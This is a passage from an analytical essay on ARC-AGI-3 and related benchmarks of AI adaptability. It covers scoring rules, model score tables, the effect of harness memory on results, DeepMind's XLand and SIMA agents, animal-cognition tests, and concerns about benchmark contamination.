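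The designers used only ideas that people seem to grasp very early in life: objects persist and collide, shapes have insides and outsides, things fall, and some things pursue aims. They avoided letters, numbers, pictures of keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that each game differed from the others. If one program could play two games and was less than half the combined length of a separate program for each, the games were probably too similar.

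The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each level that an AI system completes,

**level score = (h / a)²**

where *h* is the number of moves in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system made. The human baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first attempt. A system that takes twice as many moves scores 25 per cent, and one that takes five times as many scores 4 per cent, after which the testers stop it. Levels also count for more as they get harder. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels and fails the fourth scores 40 per cent for the game. If it takes twice as many moves as people on those three, it scores 10.

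The Foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. It invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, had ten people try each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. So some people can finish each game, but the average person doesn't finish all of them. OpenAI estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. This average includes people who gave up, which lowers it, while the human baseline comes only from those who completed each level.

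### From half a per cent to the top of the scale

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, which the paper's April revision gives as 0.50 per cent. A system would get about the same score by matching people on the first level of four of the 55 test games and failing everything else. *ARC-AGI-3* attributed the gap between people and AI partly to differences in reasoning and partly to weaknesses in exploring, revising guesses and planning under uncertainty.

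The table shows how quickly this changed, at least for these games. Both columns are for games that the Foundation keeps private.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
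| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a small technology news site's report on results that the Foundation released on 4 December. They are second-hand, but they continue the earlier trend.

Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels when it ran in the provider's harness at its highest reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Foundation found that leading models either failed to understand a game or played it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

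The standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The score counts moves, but not money or the amount of thinking between moves. Leaving these out suits Chollet's definition, which is mainly about how much experience a system needs, but a company choosing between a person and a model would also consider the price.

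### Two harnesses, two scores

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The two columns in the table differ mainly in what the model can remember. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change while it plays, so it can use what it has learned about a game only if the harness passes that information back to it before the next move.

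OpenAI explained the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol thinks privately before each move, and the official harness discarded that thinking afterwards. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. If the model had worked out what a red block did but hadn't written it down, it would have to work it out again.

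OpenAI then kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion of old moves with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history. With these settings, none of which was specific to the games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the system produced about a sixth as much text.

The Foundation tested Astra both ways on private games in September, at six levels of reasoning effort.

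| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects the score in the provider's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in this harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. With reasoning effort at "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from how this harness handles a long history. The Foundation didn't test the effects of preserving reasoning and handling history separately.

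TNW also criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because those scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a large improvement in two months.

The Foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with only the notes it chooses to keep. That is reasonable, since knowing what to write down is a useful skill. But people remember their own reasoning between moves when they are tested, so the provider's harness seems fairer for comparing AI systems with people, provided that it adds memory but no knowledge of the games.

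Some harnesses do add such knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0 on another. If a person works out a strategy and builds it into the software, that person has done part of the adapting before the model starts. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. This result would mean little if it came from public games, because anyone can study their solutions.

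Astra's two scores therefore describe two combinations of model and memory, and neither measures the model alone. In both, the model has to work out the rules from what it sees, and the harness determines how much of what it has worked out is kept for the next move. The boundary between model and harness also shifts over time. Outside researchers first got models to reason step by step by asking them to, and companies later trained models to do it without being asked.

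### Changing the goal

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has its own rules and its own way of winning, so the world and the goal vary together. If a model fails, the score doesn't show whether it misunderstood the rules or never found out the goal. DeepMind had earlier built an environment in which researchers could vary the world and the goal separately.

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team described XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground. A program generated the landscape and scattered coloured objects around it. Another part of the system generated goals from one or more simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere or getting a yellow cube onto a blue floor. The agent received its goal as an input and didn't have to infer it. Researchers could vary the landscape and the goal independently, as in the grid of kitchens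 and household jobs.

The agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The team then tested them on held-out worlds and games, including hand-made ones such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward on nearly every generated test that a person could do, but that is a low standard, and the held-out goals used the same kinds of objects and relations as the training goals. XLand shows that an agent can recombine familiar goals in unfamiliar worlds, which in Chollet's terms is broader than local generalisation but well short of extreme generalisation.

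DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team made the rules unfamiliar too, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). In the new version of XLand, objects could change when they touched. A pyramid and a sphere might turn into a cube, and the agent might not know the rule in advance. The team calculated that there were more than 10^40 possible tasks. The agent, AdA, had several tries at each task, and its weights stayed fixed, so it could improve only by remembering earlier tries. On thirty hand-made tasks that it hadn't trained on, it improved over a few tries at about the same speed as people. But AdA had already trained on an enormous number of similar tasks, so the result shows fast learning within one family of rules.

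LLMs made it possible to give agents goals in ordinary language. DeepMind trained its first SIMA agent in 2024 on human play in nine commercial video games and several research environments, and tested it on about 600 basic skills such as turning left, climbing a ladder or opening a map. SIMA 2, released in November 2025, uses a Gemini model to interpret instructions and plan, and roughly doubled the first agent's success rate. DeepMind also tested it on two games left out of its training: ASKA, in which players build a Viking settlement, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 did better than the first agent in both, but much worse than in the games it had trained on. It could also follow instructions in worlds that another DeepMind model, Genie 3, generated from a written description or a picture.

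Minecraft was less unfamiliar to SIMA 2 than the held-out tasks in XLand were to the agents tested there. SIMA 2 hadn't practised controlling a character in Minecraft, but Gemini was almost certainly trained on a lot of text about the game, since it is one of the most popular ever made. The test therefore measures whether the agent can apply what it learned from that text, and whether its control skills transfer. It can't show how SIMA 2 would do in a game with wholly unfamiliar rules.

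*NitroGen* (2026), by Loïc Magne and colleagues, trains a model on many more worlds, using 40,000 hours of video from over 1,000 games. After a little further training on a game outside that collection, the model succeeded up to 52 per cent more often, in relative terms, than one trained from scratch. But it learns by imitating players and doesn't take instructions, so its owner can't give it a new goal within a game it already plays. Like the coffee robot, it can handle a wider range of situations than of goals.

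### Tasks from animal cognition

Researchers who study animals have long had to test individuals that can't understand instructions. Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret, Marta Halina and colleagues borrowed their methods for the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition. Entrants trained agents in a simulated arena that could contain walls, ramps, tunnels, transparent barriers, and green and yellow balls that stood for food. The entrants knew which objects could appear, but not what the tests would be. The organisers ran 900 tests based on experiments with animals. In some, an agent had to go around a transparent barrier to reach food, much as MacLean's animals did with the transparent tube. In others, the food rolled out of sight and the agent had to look for it where it had disappeared. The best entries passed fewer than half of the tests.

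In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared their results with those of 30 AI agents, along with the two top-scoring entries from the competition. Children and agents did about equally well at basic navigation, such as moving towards visible food. The children did much better when they had to take a detour, work out by elimination where food must be, or remember an object that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly on tests that required using an object as a tool.

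The agents transferred the skill they could practise most directly, which was walking towards food. An agent that has learned to do this in a thousand layouts can do it in another. But to get around a barrier, it may have to move away from food it can see, against the habit that has earned it the most reward. The results for tools are harder to interpret, because the controls may have been too awkward for anyone to use an object well.

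The agents and the children had different advantages. The agents had practised in the arena for millions of steps, while the children had spent years with real walls, toys and cupboards, and many had probably played video games. Looking behind a wall for a rolling ball is therefore not a new problem for a child.

LLMs, by contrast, have been trained on text about hidden objects but haven't looked for any. In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (2024), Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues connected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to the same arena. The models received pictures of it and responded with simple movement commands. They completed some of the tests without any training in the arena, which none of the 2019 agents could have done, but children did better. All three models are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

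### Preparation that doesn't look like practice

People and LLMs have such different histories that their prior knowledge cannot be made perfectly equal. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make most of those histories irrelevant by using only basic ideas about objects and space. But the human testers also knew that games have levels, that bars may run out and that a player usually controls one of the moving things. LLMs have read about all of this too, and nobody has measured how much each side gains from it.

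Equal practice is easier to arrange, but the Foundation's tests don't quite achieve it. People got one attempt at each game and no instructions, but they played about nine games in a session, so by the last one they had learned something about what ARC-AGI-3 games are like. In the standard harness, a model keeps its notes during a game but doesn't carry them over to the next. Testing each person on a single game would remove people's advantage but would cost much more.

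Leaked material is a bigger problem for AI. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are private and used to test companies' models, and another 55 are private and used for a prize competition. Testing a model on its company's servers means sending the games to the company, which the Foundation accepts as a small risk. The public games are easier than the private ones and were deliberately made different, so knowing their solutions shouldn't help much. According to ARC Prize, one competition winner found that results on the public games were an unreliable guide to the private leaderboard. The Foundation never reports public scores on its official leaderboard, and it has released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

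A developer can also prepare a model without having seen any test item. The developer can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the successful reasoning. With enough puzzles, hardly anything in the test will be new. The Foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3, given a grid of numbers and a prompt that mentioned neither colours nor ARC, referred to the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC material, but it could have learned the colours from the public puzzles, which had been online for years, and knowing the colours isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

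The prize competitions show how far such preparation can go. Faisal reports that by December four teams had passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and that the best reached 91.25, compared with 24.03 for the previous year's winner. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on that benchmark's public leaderboard, though such a small network is unlikely to be good at much else. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, and the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, puts second place 1.40 points behind. These teams knew the format and built systems for it, so the scores reflect the teams' adaptability as well as the systems'.

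It isn't clear which group Astra resembles more. OpenAI's July article shows that the company was studying ARC-AGI-3 closely before Astra came out, but that doesn't mean it trained Astra on similar games, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Astra's score would be more convincing if Astra did nearly as well on a different kind of game designed after its training ended. A model that had learned to learn should manage this, while one that had practised thousands of similar grid games should do much worse.

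### Beyond games

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much performance can depend on the game. The model scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI notes that it had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. It also completed a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. *Slay the Spire 2* is the sequel to a popular card game with many written guides, whereas ARC-AGI-3's games have no guides or predecessors. The harness's memory settings also differed, so either they or the novelty of ARC-AGI-3's games could account for the gap.

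ARC-AGI-3 games are also simpler than most unfamiliar situations in that their rules and goals are fixed. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and the level ends when the player wins. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Someone starting a new job may get no clear signal of success for months, and the boss may change her mind about what she wants. Most players can restart a level after a mistake, but a new employee usually can't start over.

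Success on the games is nevertheless evidence of abilities that sets of familiar questions don't test. Astra had to try actions, notice what changed, guess a rule and a goal, and plan accordingly. These steps were easy to see in a separate harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would walk, and it compared its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so this run can't be compared with theirs.

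The same method could work for an unfamiliar piece of software or a laboratory instrument, where a system can try something harmless and see the result within seconds. It would work less well for a custody dispute or a patient with a rare illness, where a wrong guess can do harm that can't be undone and the result may take months to appear.
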